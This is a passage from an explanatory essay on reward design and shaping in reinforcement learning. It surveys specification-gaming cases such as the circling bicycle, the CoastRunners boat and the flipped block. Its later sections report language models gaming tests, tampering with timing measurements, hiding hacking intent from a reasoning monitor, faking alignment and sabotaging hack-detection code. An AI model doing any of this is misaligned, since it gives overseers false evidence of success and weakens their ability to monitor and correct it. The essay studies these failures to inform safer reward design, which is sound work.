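The study covers one small task, and the participants had only an hour. Professional designers have more time and can ask colleagues for advice, but they work on tasks where they can't compute the best policy to check their reward.

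Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn, and likewise two discount factors. In Hungry Thirsty, the first reward would be 1 for every step without hunger. The designer could change the second as often as necessary, as long as the designer used the first to judge which agent was best.

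## Documented cases of agents that collected the bonus and missed the goal

The agent that drank forever in Hungry Thirsty came from a one-hour exercise. Researchers have reported similar failures in real projects since the 1990s, and discussions of reward design often cite four of them. Some of these cases have been retold with changes that affect the diagnosis, so the original accounts matter.

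### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen, the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and they realised that their reward encouraged this.

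A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres gets about 100 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other. If the bonus is proportional to progress and moving away isn't penalised, ten laps earn about as much as riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away.

A potential-based bonus would have subtracted the gain during the other half of the lap, as it does in the three-state loop described earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the full task, a year before Ng and colleagues published the theorem.

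*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives a different version of the story, in which the designer rewards the agent for staying balanced and the agent rides in circles because turning toward the goal risks a fall. A penalty for riding away from the goal would not stop the circling, because the agent earns the balancing bonus whichever way it rides.

### A soccer player that kept touching the ball

In a 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues reported a case from robot soccer, which they credited to a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller. The trainers rewarded the robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. The paper does not describe a fix.

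Andre and Teller also built a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, and its scoring system shows one way to use partial credit for ball contact safely. In *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), they used genetic programming, which scores whole programs on whole games and recombines the better ones. They gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, scoring and winning, and scaled these so that each aim outweighed all the lesser ones combined. In a longer version of the paper, they explain that rewarding goals alone would have made even the first goal a "needle in a haystack".

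Each player's kicking score started at 0.5 and could improve to 0 at best, and the designers divided this score by 100. A player that only kicked the ball could therefore gain at most 0.005 points, while a goal was worth 1. The team ranked in the middle of the competition, with one win, one draw and one loss.

Making the bonus small is weaker protection than capping its total. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) gave scoring a weight of 1,000 and speed toward the ball a weight of 0.05. At a speed of 1, the robot would have to run toward the ball for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it would for a goal. That margin is wide for a short match but shrinks as episodes get longer.

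### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended goal was to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's own score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route instead of for progress around the course.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate episodes, or inferring a more sensible reward from many similar games. They did not report trying any of these on the boat.

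*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. By OpenAI's account, however, the score was the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing, and the researchers had assumed that it would reflect success in the race.

The shaping theorem only guarantees that the best policy under an existing task reward stays the best, so it is little help when that reward is missing, as it was here. If the researchers had turned the points into a potential and added no other reward, every complete episode from the same start would have earned the same total, whether or not the boat finished. They would first have needed a reward for finishing, and could then have used distance along the course as the potential.

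### A block that the robot turned over

The block-stacking case comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

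If the two blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of a flipped block is at the same height as that of a correctly stacked one. The reward therefore gave the agent no reason to stack the block, which is harder than flipping it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They add that designers can easily miss one of these conditions.

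Agents can exploit gaps in human judgment too. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a 2017 grasping experiment in which people evaluated a simulated robot hand from camera images. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### Three faults and their remedies

A bonus can fail because the agent can collect it repeatedly, because the wrong state satisfies it, or because it is worth more than the goal. These faults overlap, since even a small bonus outweighs the goal if the agent collects it often enough, but they need different fixes. Giving the bonus only once stops a loop but doesn't prevent the agent from earning it by turning a block upside down. Reducing the bonus helps if it is too large, but the agent can still collect it repeatedly.

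| Case | Main fault | Would a potential-based bonus have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rewarded for progress | Repeatable bonus | Yes, because riding away would cancel the gain |
| Soccer player | Repeatable bonus | Yes, because losing contact with the ball would cancel the gain |
| Boat | Repeatable bonus | Only with a separate reward for finishing |
| Block | Wrong state satisfies the bonus | Only with a separate reward for stacking |
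| Bicycle rewarded for balancing, in Parr's version | Bonus outweighs the goal | Yes, because staying balanced would not keep adding reward |

"Yes" here means that the intended behaviour would remain the best policy under the earlier conditions on the discount factor and the final potential. The agent might still learn that behaviour slowly.

The driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked also belong to the third kind. If distance travelled had been used as a potential, the crash would have cancelled the car's credit for progress, leaving only the penalty.

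### Language models and faulty checkers

A language model that receives one reward at the end of an answer cannot collect it twice, so loops like the boat's are less of a concern. The checker that grades the answer can still be wrong, and several prominent reports from 2025 describe such errors.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, reported that the model sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a similar problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model found general ways to make the tests count as passed without solving the tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning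 caught 95% of these hacks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about hacks, it eventually learned to keep hacking without revealing its intention.

Partial credit caused neither problem. A program that makes a faulty checker report success gets full marks under either a binary or a pass-rate reward. In some groups of answers, the binary reward would reinforce the hack more strongly. Suppose one of 16 programs exploits the checker and the other 15 are genuine attempts that fail. Under GRPO, the hack's advantage is about 3.9 with a binary reward. With a pass-rate reward, it is about 1.7 if the failed attempts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

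A shorter horizon would not have helped either. If a hack takes 200 tokens and an honest solution takes 2,000, a discount factor of 0.9999 per token leaves the hack with 98% of its reward and the solution with 82%. A potential-based bonus would not have changed which policy was best under the faulty checker.

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the time measurement instead. METR identified reward hacking in 39 of 128 o3 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions,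 o3 answered no, so ignorance of the goal is a poor explanation for the hacking.

RE-Bench gives graded scores, but the timing example went wrong because the agent could interfere with the measurement. METR also observed a finished model, not its training, so its results show that o3 would exploit a faulty score but not which training reward, if any, taught it to do so.

### What a model learns from getting away with it

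In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks through additional documents or instructions. When they then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be vulnerable, the model learned to exploit the tests.

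Around the time hacking became common, the model also began to do worse on tests of behaviour unrelated to passing programming tests. It cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some misbehaviour persisted when it acted as an agent.

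Preventing the hacks prevented this wider change. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting also prevented most of it. The model still hacked the tests, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This suggests that the model had been learning something about how it should behave, as well as a trick for passing tests. The boat's mistake was confined to one game, but a language model uses the same network for every task, so what it learns from hacking tests can affect its behaviour elsewhere.

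The faulty reward again came from the checker, so all-or-nothing scoring would not have fixed it. The experiment also does not estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers deliberately supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where those hacks worked.

Some of the language-model failures described earlier do trace back to the three tools.

| Case | What earned reward | Main cause |
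|---|---|---|
| Lua programs that printed a constant | Running without an error | Partial credit |
| Household agents that sought predictable observations | Better predictions | Shaping bonus, amplified by normalisation |
| Tests written to be easy to pass | Passing them at the next step | Long horizon and a judge that ignored coverage |
| Answers that met only part of a rubric item | The judge's acceptance | Faulty checker |
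| Programs written for particular tests (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Passing the tests | Faulty checker |
| Programs that avoided the tests (OpenAI) | Passing the tests | Faulty checker |
| Hacked programming environments (Anthropic, November 2025) | Passing the tests | Faulty checker |

In the case of the easy tests, the horizon was too long for the reward, so MONA removed the incentive to write them by not looking ahead. In the rubric case, partial credit is hard to separate completely from the faulty checker, because the judge gave full credit for work that deserved only part of it.

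Removing partial credit fixed the Lua programs when Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried it, but it would not have fixed the last three cases in the table. Those needed tests that cover the real task, an environment the program cannot tamper with, or a separate check that the agent does not train on.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. The list shows that these failures happen in many kinds of task, but not how often, because the total number of projects is unknown. Even with that total, the list would not give a failure rate for shaping, because it includes simulator bugs and flawed human feedback as well as bad bonuses.

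Many designers have trained working agents using bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simple, direct shaping that can change the best policy. Andre and Teller's evolved team is another example. These successes don't prove that the rewards were correct, because a more capable agent might find a loophole that these agents missed. But lists of failures leave out such successes, so counting famous failures is a poor way to estimate the risk.

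The collections probably miss many failures too. A boat going in circles is easy to spot and makes a good story. A driving agent that accepts slightly too much risk, or a program that works except on inputs its tests omit, can look like a success. METR's figures show how much the number of failures found can depend on what the agent can see and how closely someone looks.
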